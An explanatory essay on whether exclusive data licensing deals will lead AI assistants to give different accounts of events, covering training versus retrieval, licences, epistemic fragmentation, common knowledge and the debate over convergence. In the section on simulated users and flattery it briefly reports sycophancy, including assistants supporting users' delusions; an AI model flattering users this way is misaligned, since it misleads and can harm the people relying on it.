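# Whether exclusive data deals will give AI assistants, and the people who use them, different pictures of the world

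## How AI assistants come to know different things

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, combines a language model with search tools and standing instructions. People now ask assistants many of the questions they once took to a search engine, a reference book or a newspaper. The companies that build assistants have started paying for news archives, forum posts, books and business records, and some of this material goes to only one company. The worry is that exclusive access will lead assistants to give different accounts of the same events, and that people who rely on different assistants will gradually stop sharing a common set of facts.

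### Training data, retrieval and post-training

Assistants draw on training data and on retrieval, which *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) treats as separate pipelines. Training data is the text a model learned from before release. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts that text well. The model can then answer without looking anything up, but it usually cannot identify the page a fact came from, and the training data contains nothing newer than the day collection stopped. Retrieval means looking up documents while answering. The assistant turns the user's question into search queries, a search system returns candidate pages, a ranking step picks a few, and the model writes its answer from those.

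How much each route contributes depends on the question. For same-day news, chatbots rely mainly on retrieval. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions from fresh BBC stories and put them to six chatbots. On the American and Canadian questions, the chatbots scored 89–97% with web search on and 51–61% with it off. Blind guessing would score 20%, so training still helped. A model that has learned the history of a long dispute can often infer the latest development. Over 70% of all errors came from retrieval, because the search found either nothing useful or the wrong page. When a chatbot reached the right page, it almost always extracted the right answer.

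What an assistant retrieves can also change overnight, whereas what it learns from training changes only when a company trains a model again. Klonick and DiResta cite figures from one analytics firm in which Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from 3.83% to about 0.5% within days in August 2026, with no public explanation.

After a model has learned most of what it knows, developers train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it follows instructions, declines certain requests and keeps a certain tone. This stage, called post-training, probably adds little factual knowledge, but it controls how much of its knowledge the assistant shares, such as whether it states a disputed figure flatly, hedges it or refuses to discuss it. The legal essay *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) accordingly lists both alignment methods and the composition of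 the data among the things regulation would have to cover. The company's standing instructions to the assistant also shape its answers. Of the five leading products that Suzgun and colleagues tested, only Grok and Claude have instructions published in a form anyone can quote. Because of post-training and these instructions, two assistants with identical data can answer differently, so a difference in answers is weak evidence of a difference in data.

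### What a licence permits

A publisher can sell permission to train on a text without selling permission to retrieve it, or the reverse. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) defines a format in which websites post terms for crawlers to read, with a separate label for each use. "Ai-train" covers training and fine-tuning. "Ai-input" covers feeding the text to a model so that it can write an answer, and "ai-index" covers keeping the text in an AI system's retrieval database. "Search" covers links and short excerpts but excludes AI-written summaries. A newspaper that permits "ai-input" and "ai-index" but prohibits "ai-train" lets an assistant use its stories to answer questions but not to train later models.

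The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that training and retrieval both involve copying, according to passages excerpted by the Copyright Clearance Center. Both therefore raise a licensing question, though whether a given copy needs permission is a separate legal matter. A model keeps what it learned after a training contract ends, but an assistant loses access to the licensed pages when a retrieval licence lapses. Some retrieval licences charge by use. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes payments that depend on how an AI product used the text and whether it credited the publisher. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 deals, sees training becoming less common in them, according to *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026). However, *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher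 Licensing Deals* (MediaPost, 2026) noted that Google was reportedly seeking broader permissions in summer 2026, including for training.

None of these permissions is inherently exclusive. Access becomes exclusive when a contract requires it, when one company owns the material, or when a website admits one company's crawler and asks the others to stay out. A blog post, *The New Information Borders*, argues that the large models still share most of their training text but that their access to material for retrieval is already diverging. The post offers no measurements, but its distinction between training and retrieval is useful.

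### Missing facts, contradictions and framing

An invented example shows how unequal access to news could lead AI assistants to know different things. The school board of Wexley votes 4 to 3 to close Hill Street School in June. The only reporter at the meeting is from the *Wexley Courier*. She reports the vote, that enrolment has fallen from 310 pupils to 190, and that the board has put off a roof repair for six years. The *Courier* has licensed its text to the company behind assistant A and blocks every other company's crawler.

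When a parent asks whether the school is closing, assistant A gives the date and the vote, while assistant B says only that it can find no report of a closure. An assistant's factual picture consists of the claims it will state as true and what it leaves out because it doesn't know. Assistant B's picture is missing a fact, though it has stated nothing false.

Now suppose that B's search finds the district's calendar, posted before the vote, and B replies that Hill Street opens for the new school year on 3 September. The assistants contradict each other, though each has reported its source faithfully. Gaps can easily become contradictions in this way, because a search that misses the right page often returns a related one. Suzgun and colleagues found a real case when they asked chatbots about Indian merchant mariners. A BBC Hindi article gave their share of the global maritime workforce as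 7%, but the chatbots answered from English-language maritime sources, which gave it as 10–12%. Of the 1,497 errors the team classified, 490 were of this kind, in which the assistant relies on a relevant page with different details.

A week later the district posts a formal notice, and both assistants have the fact of the closure. They can still frame it differently, which means presenting the agreed facts with different emphasis, causes, comparisons or wording. Assistant A, drawing on the *Courier*, explains the closure by the neglected roof and the split vote. Assistant B, drawing on the notice, explains it by falling enrolment. One parent concludes that the board let the school decay, and the other that the town had too few children. Every sentence in both answers is true, but the selection of facts can be enough to produce these different conclusions. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large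 Language Models* (2026) tested ten models and found that leading models often drew on a narrow range of answers where many valid ones existed, and so "shape which knowledge becomes salient". Post-training could produce the same split between A and B even if both had access to both documents.

### Epistemic fragmentation and its neighbours

How much such differences matter to a public depends partly on whether people can notice them. *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) describes how targeted advertising can prevent this. Readers of a printed newspaper know that every other reader saw the same advertisements, so a teacher who spots one that exploits teenagers' worries about their bodies can complain on their behalf. Online, the platform may show that advertisement only to teenagers. Each person's "personal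 context", meaning who they are and what the platform shows them, is hidden from everyone else. Milano and colleagues called this lack of shared context epistemic fragmentation, and expected it wherever online systems filter and personalise what people see.

Applied to assistants, the term means that groups of people draw on different information and cannot easily see or compare what the others received. It fits imperfectly, because a Wexley parent could ask a second assistant the same question in under a minute, while the teacher cannot call up an advertisement aimed at someone else. The main obstacle is that the parent has no reason to check, since the answer arrives in private and nothing in it shows that the *Courier*'s article is missing. Klonick and DiResta make a similar point when they complain that models carry no "ingredient label".

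Knowing different things is distinct from polarisation, which concerns attitudes. People who have all read the same reports can still move apart in their attitudes, and Wexley's parents may know different things about the school without disagreeing about anything.

The closest existing concept is the epistemic bubble, which *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen 2020) describes as a network with inadequate coverage because it omits relevant sources, perhaps by accident. Nguyen imagines a group of reliable aesthetics professors who keep one another informed about opera and ballet but miss their country's slide into fascism. Exposure to the missing information can end a bubble, but members of an echo chamber share beliefs that discredit outsiders in advance, so they dismiss contrary evidence. Assistant B's users are in a bubble about Hill Street, which reading the *Courier* would end.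 A data licence gives nobody a reason to distrust a rival assistant, so an echo chamber would need some further cause.

Bubbles and fragmentation can also occur separately. If the *Courier* had licensed its text to no one, the users of both assistants would be in the same bubble, with no fragmentation between them. Conversely, as Milano and colleagues point out, a person can see varied content and still not know what other people see. Error is distinct from fragmentation too. If the *Courier* misprints the closing date and both assistants repeat it, the town shares a mistake, and fragmentation can occur without anyone being mistaken.

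### Shared and common knowledge

Knowledge is shared when most members of a public have it, and it is common knowledge when each also knows that the others have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which every student has privately learned that the instructor will be late, and each may think she is the only one who knows. When one student mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that everyone knows.

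Strictly defined, common knowledge requires infinitely many levels of mutual knowledge. Write $K_i(A)$ for "person $i$ knows $A$". First-level mutual knowledge, $K^1(A)$, holds when everyone in the group knows $A$; the second level, $K^2(A)$, holds when everyone knows $K^1(A)$, and so on. No one can think infinitely many thoughts about other people's thoughts, so the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), required only a public basis, meaning a state of affairs that everyone has reason to believe in, that gives everyone reason to believe the others have the same reason, and that indicates the fact in question. The student's remark is such a basis. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, since what people hold in common this way need not be knowledge, or even true.

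A front page on every doorstep in Wexley would be a basis in Lewis's sense, but a private answer from an assistant is not one by itself. If all assistants reliably gave the same answer, and everyone knew that they did, a parent could infer from her own answer what her neighbours would hear. Exclusive data weaken that inference even where the assistants agree, because she cannot tell when they do. Clark (2025) writes in *Common Ground* that people who want to do things together must act on what they believe they share. Fifty parents who each know about the closure but suppose that the others have not heard may therefore never organise a protest.

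### Measuring the difference

The easiest way to measure how much assistants differ is to compare the sources they cite. The Jaccard index divides the number of sources that both assistants cite by the number that either cites, so identical lists score 1 and lists with no sources in common score 0. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared the 20 most-cited websites of ten AI search platforms and found a mean score of 0.201. Two platforms with that score share six or seven of their 20 sites. Language accounts for part of the gap, since the Chinese and English platforms cite mostly different sites.

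A low overlap score between two assistants needs a baseline, because even a single assistant can draw on different sites when asked the same question again. In *Ask Again* (2026), the sites behind repeated answers to the same question overlapped by 0.54 on average for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.85 for Perplexity. Those figures compare single answers, whereas Liu and colleagues compared lists drawn from a whole set of questions, so one score cannot simply be subtracted from the other. A fair test would ask both assistants the same question repeatedly and check whether they overlap less with each other than each does with itself.

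Citations are also an incomplete record of where an assistant's information comes from. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), ChatGPT linked 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini 10.1, while Perplexity linked nothing in 96% of its answers. Assistants can use knowledge from training without citing a source. Different sources also often carry the same fact. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, whose questions all came from BBC stories, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never cited the BBC but answered 85.0% and 90.4% of the questions correctly.

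The overlap between assistants' claims is a closer measure of what users take away. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, developed most of the method needed to measure it. They collected many answers on each topic, had a language model split them into single claims, and grouped the claims that imply one another. They then scored the variety within one system's answers as $\exp(-\sum p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$. A score of 50 means that the answers are as varied as if they drew evenly on 50 distinct claims. The team also ran models with and without retrieved pages, which helps to separate the two routes. To compare two assistants, one could pool their claims and count the groups to which both contribute. This requires careful sampling because rare claims take longer to appear when answers are varied. Wright and colleagues trimmed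 their samples to equal estimated coverage for this reason.

The rate of contradiction is the share of questions answered by both assistants on which their answers cannot both be right. It would not capture the case of the Wexley parent who heard of no closure, because leaving out a fact does not contradict it. Claim overlap would be lower in that case, but it might also be lower just because one answer is shorter. Both measures miss most differences in framing, since two answers can make the same claims but order them differently and give them different amounts of space.

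### The four links

All of these measures compare assistants. Differences between assistants divide the public only if four conditions hold. One company must have exclusive access to material that matters. That access must lead to different answers, despite any substitutes available elsewhere. The people who get those answers must form separate audiences, with few of them consulting a second assistant or hearing the news some other way. And that separation must leave the public with less shared knowledge than it would otherwise have had.

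In Wexley, the chain could break at any of these points. The district might post its notice on the night of the vote, Assistant B might find a forum post that repeats the *Courier*'s story, or parents might tell each other at the school gate. A letter from the district to every household would restore common knowledge as well as shared knowledge. The chain should hold best for local, specialised and very recent matters, which few reporters cover and few users would think to check twice. This fits the errors that Suzgun and colleagues catalogued, in which outright retrieval failures clustered on hyper-local details, minor names and the specifics of regional events.

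## The view that exclusive data will divide the public

Kate Klonick, a law professor, and Renée DiResta, a public policy researcher, have made the most detailed case for worry. They think debate about AI and public information has focused too much on what people add to the supply, such as foreign propaganda and machine-written junk. They worry more about routine decisions inside AI companies: which sources an assistant retrieves, which reference works anyone keeps up to date, and which datasets a company buys. They call the cumulative effect "invisible source skew". Each decision may make commercial sense, and the skew can arise without anyone intending it.

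Skew could push every assistant in the same direction, so it divides people only when the companies' decisions differ.

### Three cases of skew

Reddit, a discussion site, has licensed its posts to both OpenAI and Google. ChatGPT's citations of Reddit began to fall sharply on 8 August 2026, the day ChatGPT changed how it turns a question into search queries. Promptwatch, the analytics firm that reported the fall, could not rule out a fault in its own data collection, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). A fault now looks unlikely, because Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) also reported a drop in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit, of 89% in the week to 16 August.

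Outsiders still don't know why ChatGPT's citations of Reddit fell. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) tried to find out whether OpenAI had told ChatGPT to avoid Reddit but couldn't, because the company conceals the assistant's standing instructions. The cause of an earlier fall, from about 10% of citations to about 2% in September 2025, was also unclear. One popular theory was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once, though the analytics firm Semrush doubted that this explained the whole drop. If the theory was even partly right, a small change at Google altered how much OpenAI's product drew on Reddit.

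This is good evidence that an assistant's sources can shift suddenly without its users knowing. It is weaker evidence about exclusive data, since OpenAI had a licence for Reddit's posts and ChatGPT largely stopped citing them anyway. The case does show products diverging in how much they cite Reddit, since over the same period its citations fell by only 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode. But Promptwatch and Brandlight counted citations, and the answers may have changed much less.

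The second case is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 and that its chatbot, Grok, writes and edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision on any of them in the previous three months. The queue held 13,002 suggestions, including the news that SpaceX had gone public in June. Articles could still have changed without a recorded decision, so they also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

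An outdated encyclopedia matters more if assistants rely on it. An analysis from March 2026 counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 70 times as many. The count predates the freeze, so it doesn't measure how often assistants passed on outdated articles. Grokipedia started updating again around the end of September. Camestros Felapton (2026), in *Slopopedia lurches back*, noted that the site now recorded deaths since April but still had many errors on its less prominent pages. Because nothing about Grokipedia was exclusive, this is more a case of shared error than of division.

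Only the third case involves exclusive access. Spirit Airlines, an American carrier, shut down in May 2026, and in August Google won the bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal records with a $10 million bid. They include about 100 million emails, 500 million Teams messages and 7.2 billion records of competitors' fares. The flight attendants' union opposed the sale on privacy grounds, then withdrew its objection when Google agreed to leave out medical and disciplinary records and to let an independent assessor review the anonymised data. A judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

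Klonick and DiResta point out that this record of a failed company, which economists, historians and regulators might have studied, may instead serve a single AI developer. A bankruptcy court exists to recover money for creditors and has no reason to consider who else might need the material. They also see a selection problem, since no working company would sell 100 million internal emails. Models may therefore learn how businesses operate disproportionately from businesses that collapsed. They concede that nobody outside Google knows how much weight the records will get.

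The Spirit records will probably affect an assistant's skill at office work more than its account of public events. The experts Smalley cites expect the records to help train AI agents for professional tasks. Google's ownership of the airline's emails is unlikely to change the answer someone gets about an election or a school closure.

### Exclusive access without exclusive contracts

Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, calls exclusivity between publishers and AI developers "extraordinarily rare" in the deals she could review. This would weaken the view if it depended on exclusive contracts, but Radsch, who directs a journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, argues that large companies can get much the same advantage by other means.

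She sorts the data used in AI systems into four kinds: what a company and its users produce, what it licenses, what it collects from the open web, and what its own models generate. A company that controls several of these can use each to strengthen the others. Google learns from searches and from the more than 500 hours of video that people upload to YouTube every minute, and it has told other companies that training on YouTube breaks its terms of service. X shared its users' posts with xAI and restricted other companies' access. Neither arrangement needed a contract with a publisher. People's questions and clicks in the resulting products then become more data that rivals never see.

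Radsch also describes "functional exclusivity", in which a licence that looks open ties a publisher to one company's cloud service or tools. She is writing about competition and accepts that licensed data is unlikely to decide the market as long as rivals can license it too. Still, if she is right, a count of exclusive contracts will understate how much material only one assistant can use.

Website owners add to the effect unintentionally. *The New Information Borders* gives the example of a site that allows Anthropic's crawler but blocks OpenAI's, perhaps because it has a deal with one company or dislikes the other. A second site licenses only to OpenAI, and a third blocks everyone. Thousands of such choices, each reasonable, could leave every assistant with different evidence. The separation is incomplete, however, because a site's crawler instructions are requests that companies can ignore.

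### Why hidden sources might be worse than partisan newspapers

Partisan newspapers also gave their readers different pictures of events, and democracies lived with them. Klonick and DiResta accept that newspapers, libraries and encyclopedias were never neutral, but argue that people could see who was making the choices. Someone who bought a conservative paper knew it was conservative, could allow for its slant, and knew that her neighbour was reading something else. A ChatGPT user can tell very little from the name about which sources were used for today's answer, or whether they are the same as last week's.

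Marius Dragomir's *Who Owns the Answer* (2026) develops the point from research on media ownership. Ten years ago, he writes, a citizen looking up a recent government decision could normally trace the account she found to an organisation with a known owner, editorial line and legal responsibility. Now she may get a fluent summary from one company's product, running on a second company's model and drawing on a third company's reporting. Dragomir calls this "post-authorial" information. Reporters still write the underlying stories, but the user experiences the answer as the system's work. If the answer is wrong, she cannot easily tell whether to complain to the publisher, the AI company or the search engine.

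Assistants often cite sources, which weakens the argument somewhat, but few people seem to follow the links. Dragomir cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. Those who saw an AI summary clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits, though people may behave differently in a longer conversation with an assistant. A list of citations also doesn't show what is missing. The Wexley parent whose assistant didn't have the *Courier* could click on every link and still not learn that the school board had voted.

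Checking the answers for accuracy would not solve this either. In Dragomir's example, an assistant correctly reports what parliament passed yesterday but cites only the government's press release, so the user misses the opposition's reaction and any independent reporting. A fact-checker would find no errors in that answer, or in the two accounts of why Hill Street School closed.

The comparison overstates newspapers' advantages in some respects. Readers could see the masthead, but not the stories an editor had dropped or the press release behind an article. They also couldn't ask the paper for the other side's case, which an assistant will usually give on request. The point about stability is stronger. A newspaper's slant was familiar and usually changed slowly, so readers could learn to correct for it. Reddit's presence in ChatGPT's answers mostly disappeared within about a week, too quickly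 for anyone to learn to correct for it.

### From exclusive access to a divided public

None of these writers makes the full argument that exclusive data will divide the public, but their arguments can be combined to cover the four links. The best-supported link is that companies obtain material their rivals cannot use. For example, Google bought Spirit's records and owns YouTube, and website owners allow some crawlers and block others. These examples give little indication of how much of the material bears on public questions.

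Holders of the view next argue, mostly by inference, that exclusive material changes the answers assistants give. An assistant cannot report what it has never read, so unequal access should produce different answers. This reasoning is sound only when the fact is not available from another source. The assistants that answered most questions about BBC stories almost never cited the BBC, because they could find the facts elsewhere.

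This view holds that people will split into separate audiences because each person habitually uses one assistant. The main reason given for the habit is that an assistant's sources are hidden, so people cannot see what theirs lacks and have little reason to try a second one.

Dragomir's scenario for 2035 gives the clearest picture of the loss of shared knowledge. A citizen asks an AI agent what the government decided overnight and gets a concise answer based on a government page, a large national publisher and a general database. The answer leaves out the local outlet that uncovered the issue, which is outside the agent's preferred retrieval network, and an unlicensed minority-language newspaper that has followed it for months. No law has been broken, but licensing has become what he calls an "epistemic gate".

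However, this scenario would not necessarily divide the public. If every agent leaves out the same local outlet, people are worse informed but not divided. Dragomir himself says that regulators in this future could not tell whether agents were giving people a common baseline or "fragmented informational silos". Klonick and DiResta object only that nobody outside the companies can inspect or contest the choices, which would be a problem even if all assistants made the same ones.

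### How many answers might be affected

An invented estimate gives a sense of scale. None of its numbers comes from a measurement. Suppose that 10% of the questions people put to assistants turn on material that only one company can use, that exclusive access changes the answer to 30% of those questions, and that 70% of people use only one assistant and so never see the alternative. If the three proportions are independent, the share of exchanges affected is

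$$0.10 \times 0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.021,$$

or about 2%. The first figure is probably generous, since much of what people want from assistants, such as help with an email or a recipe, depends on nobody's exclusive archive. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. Lowering the first two figures to 3% and 10% brings it down to 0.2%, while 20%, 50% and 90% would give 9%.

Holders of the view can reply that, although only 2% of exchanges would be affected, those exchanges would cluster in local, recent and disputed matters. Suppose, again inventing the numbers, that such matters make up 5% of all exchanges but 80% of the affected ones. Then exclusive data would affect about a third of exchanges on those matters ($0.021 \times 0.80 / 0.05 \approx 0.34$) and less than 0.5% of all other exchanges. The people of Wexley could get different answers about their own school board even if they got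 the same answers about tax law and world history.

The plausibility of the clustering depends on who signs the deals. Dragomir cites Radsch and Montoya's 2026 map of the licensing market, which shows that local, regional, ethnic, indigenous and non-English-language journalism remains largely outside the paid core. That supports the idea that assistants will be weakest on local matters, but not, by itself, the idea that they will differ from one another, because a small paper with no licensing deals may be equally open or equally closed to all of them. Local news would divide a town only if the sole outlet covering a subject let in one company and kept out the others, as the *Courier* did. Many outlets cover disputed national questions, so an assistant without access to one outlet can usually use another, and any split is more likely to appear in the framing than in missing facts.

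## The view that assistants pull people together

Other writers expect assistants to bring people's pictures of the world closer together. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, sorts communication technologies by their effect on a population's sense of reality. He calls the printing press "epistemically diverging" because it spread Protestant ideas across sixteenth-century Europe and let scholars compare texts and see where they conflicted. Social media also has a diverging effect, because its algorithms choose different material for each person. American network television had the opposite effect. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts.

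Matthews attributes the networks' sameness partly to how few there were. With only two rivals, a channel has much less to gain from being different than it would with dozens. There are also few leading assistants, but xAI has tried to set Grok apart politically, so Grok is a useful test of whether they differ. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users of X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she hadn't, which angered many conservatives in the thread. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. He concludes that assistants converge, because they behave much the same for everyone until a user gives them context.

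The philosopher Dan Williams built on this argument in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026). He calls language models a "technocratising" force, meaning they return influence to experts after social media moved it towards popular opinion. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams also thinks assistants can persuade people whom experts cannot, because they stay polite and can address each person's doubts, which no mass medium could do. He describes his thesis as "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own extensive use of the models.

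### Why assistants might agree

Williams's main economic argument is that AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence, and partisan or false answers make that product less valuable. Williams adds, in a passage quoted by Roper in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, that false answers also expose a company to lawsuits and bad publicity. Kotran (2026) argues in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* that companies build accurate models because business customers such as lawyers, bankers and consultants need accurate answers, and that everyone else who uses the same models benefits.

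This argument is weaker for free products. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, the psychologists William Brady and Eli Finkel point out that products funded by advertising make money by holding users' attention, as social media does. They doubt that convergence will happen at all.

Even if companies do compete on accuracy, their assistants could end up with different information, because a company that wants to sell better answers has a reason to buy material that its rivals lack. This competition should still discourage contradictions between assistants, since at least one of two contradictory answers is wrong.

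Matthews's other reason is that the companies train their models on very similar text. The historian Stephen Mihm (2026) adds, in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, that a model tends towards the middle of opinion because it produces the likeliest answer given its training data. This is too simple, because post-training also changes a model's answers, and the most common claim in a body of text need not be a moderate one. An article in the opinion magazine UnHerd argues more specifically that models lean towards sources that elites consider credible. If every company's model gives extra weight to the same journals, reference works and large newspapers, the models could give similar answers even on questions that divide the wider internet.

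Similar training text explains assistants' agreement about history or medicine better than their agreement about this morning's news, which they get mainly through retrieval. The Minneapolis case involved recent news, but anyone could watch the video, whereas nobody filmed the vote on Hill Street School and only the *Courier* sent a reporter.

### Facts that escape a licence

Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts reported, which makes it harder for one company to keep a published fact to itself. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a publisher could copy names and telephone numbers from another company's directory, even though that company had done the work of collecting them. A regional newspaper can therefore take the facts of the closure from the *Courier*'s story and report them in its own words. If the regional paper lets assistant B's crawler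 read its site, B can tell parents about the vote without a licence from the *Courier*. Such copying may partly explain why chatbots could find facts from BBC stories on other sites.

The law has some exceptions. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from taking a competitor's fresh reports and selling them as its own. American courts have since narrowed that doctrine considerably. European Union law also lets the makers of some databases stop others from extracting substantial parts of them, though this right probably matters more for business records than for news.

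The practical limits seem more important. Someone has to read the original story and think it worth repeating. Dozens of outlets will repeat the result of a national election within minutes, but a 4–3 vote by Wexley's school board may interest none of them. Rewritten stories are also often shorter. The regional paper might report the vote but leave out the neglected roof, and then only assistant A could explain that the school closed because of the state of the building. Copying therefore spreads headline facts more reliably than the details on which framing depends. It cannot spread unpublished material, such as Spirit Airlines' internal emails.

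### The *Financial Times* simulation

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from John Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* column of 28 March 2026, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He compared OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek, using tens of thousands of survey responses about policy preferences and social and political beliefs. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the responses came from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey.

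No real users took part. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who criticised the column in UnHerd (2026), describes the method. Burn-Murdoch had language models play the part of users. He gave half of these simulated users political views taken from the survey and gave the other half none, then had them discuss political subjects with each chatbot. To estimate a user's opinion after the conversation, he averaged the user's starting position and the chatbot's response, with weights of 80% and 20%. If $u$ is the user's starting position and $m$ is the position the chatbot expresses, the new position is

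$$u' = 0.8u + 0.2m.$$

All four models moved people with extreme views towards the centre. Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, so it moved most people to the right but moderated the views of the most conservative. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled users towards the centre-left by similar amounts and moderated the views of people on the far left. Burn-Murdoch also found that the chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism. These theories are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

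The finding on conspiracy theories is the most relevant to shared knowledge because it concerns claims of fact, while the other results concern political attitudes. The conspiracy theory finding also doesn't depend on the formula.

The formula itself produces much of the convergence. If a chatbot gives two users the same answer, the distance between them afterwards is

$$(0.8u_1 + 0.2m) - (0.8u_2 + 0.2m) = 0.8(u_1 - u_2).$$

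Users in the simulation end up a fifth closer together whatever the chatbot's answer is, so a chatbot that gave everyone the same extremist answer would also make its users more alike. The simulation can still show whether the chatbots' answers are moderate and whether they change to suit the user.

The formula also shows how assistants could reduce polarisation while moving some like-minded users apart. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), Grok answers at 6 and GPT at 4; these positions are invented. If two people both start at 5, the one who uses Grok moves to 5.2 and the one who uses GPT moves to 4.8, which opens a gap of 0.4. But a Grok user who starts at 10 moves to 9.2 and a GPT user who starts at 0 moves to 0.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 8.4. Burn-Murdoch's results are therefore compatible with a less polarised public whose opinions depend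 slightly on which assistant each person uses.

### Simulated users and flattery

Rosen-Birch's most convincing objection is to the 20% weight. Burn-Murdoch supported it with a study in *Science* by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. Rosen-Birch writes that the study measured how far models could shift real people's views when researchers had instructed the models to persuade. It is not evidence that an ordinary answer moves everyone a fifth of the way towards the assistant's position. Many people will not be open to persuasion on a contentious subject.

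He also argues that one language model talking to another is a poor guide to how people change their minds, since models tend to agree with each other. But Burn-Murdoch says he calculated the simulated users' new positions from the formula, rather than asking them whether they had changed their minds. The simulated users still mattered because the chatbots were responding to their messages, and a real person might ask more leading questions or argue for longer. The larger problem is that nobody measured real people's beliefs before and after a conversation.

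Rosen-Birch's last objection is that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them. In the formula, a chatbot that repeated each user's opinion would have $m = u$, and nobody would move. But Burn-Murdoch reports in the column that his result held after he accounted for sycophancy, and that chatbots with information about a user's politics still moved committed partisans away from extreme beliefs. However, a simulated conversation may not capture what happens when someone confides in the same assistant for months.

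Matthews's main reservation is also about sycophancy. He suspects that severe cases, in which an assistant supports a user's delusions, affect a minority of people who have given it a great deal of context. He expects companies to train the behaviour out to avoid large payouts to people it harms, but he isn't sure. Personalisation could weaken his argument even without flattery, because assistants would no longer behave in much the same way for everyone. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* predicts that assistants will learn what each user knows, likes and values, and repackage information to match. Experiments with real users can test these possibilities better than the simulation could.

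Critics have also questioned the comparison with social media. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) argues that social media exposes people to more viewpoints than traditional outlets do, and that outlets such as the *New York Times* and Fox News have amplified polarisation more consistently. If that is right, social media has done less damage for assistants to repair, though assistants could still make people's pictures of the world more alike.

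### Critics who fear convergence

Some critics accept that assistants pull people together but think this may be bad. Mihm compares chatbots to Walter Cronkite, the CBS newsreader who ended his broadcasts with "And that's the way it is". He thinks television in that period reduced polarisation, but by oversimplifying events and pushing dissenters to the margins. He expects chatbots to have the same bias towards conventional wisdom, and fears "a new kind of groupthink".

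*The revenge of Thomas Friedman* (Banjo, 2026) complains that an assistant's recommendations are stale. Shelly Banjo, an editor at Semafor, asked an exceptionally well-read friend for the best business books he had read recently. He sent her a list from Claude that began with Thomas Friedman's *The World Is Flat*, published in 2005. This is one anecdote, but it shows how an assistant can narrow what people pass on to one another without stating anything false.

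Matthews and Williams share some of this concern. Matthews recalls that CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the American South to challenge segregation. Matthews calls the networks' consensus "inherently limited and slanted" because they relied heavily on politicians, diplomats and other official sources. A few years later Smith could have said the same things on air without trouble, because opinion had changed in the country and in the newsrooms. Williams, according to Hvylya, warns that experts are sometimes wrong and that losing epistemic diversity could be dangerous. He and Matthews still expect the benefits to be worth having. They disagree with Mihm and Banjo mainly about how much a shared picture is worth when parts of it are wrong or missing.

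Simple arithmetic shows what a shared source changes. Suppose that an assistant is wrong on 5% of questions. If everyone in Wexley uses it, the whole town is wrong on 5% of questions. Now suppose that half the town uses a second assistant, which is also wrong on 5% of questions but makes its mistakes independently. Then exactly one half of the town is wrong on

$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095,$$

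or 9.5% of questions, and the whole town is wrong on only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, or 0.25%. The average resident is wrong equally often in both cases. With two assistants, however, when one half of the town is wrong the other half nearly always has the right answer, and a conversation at the school gate could expose the mistake. That benefit disappears if people never compare answers, and it shrinks if the assistants tend to make the same mistakes.

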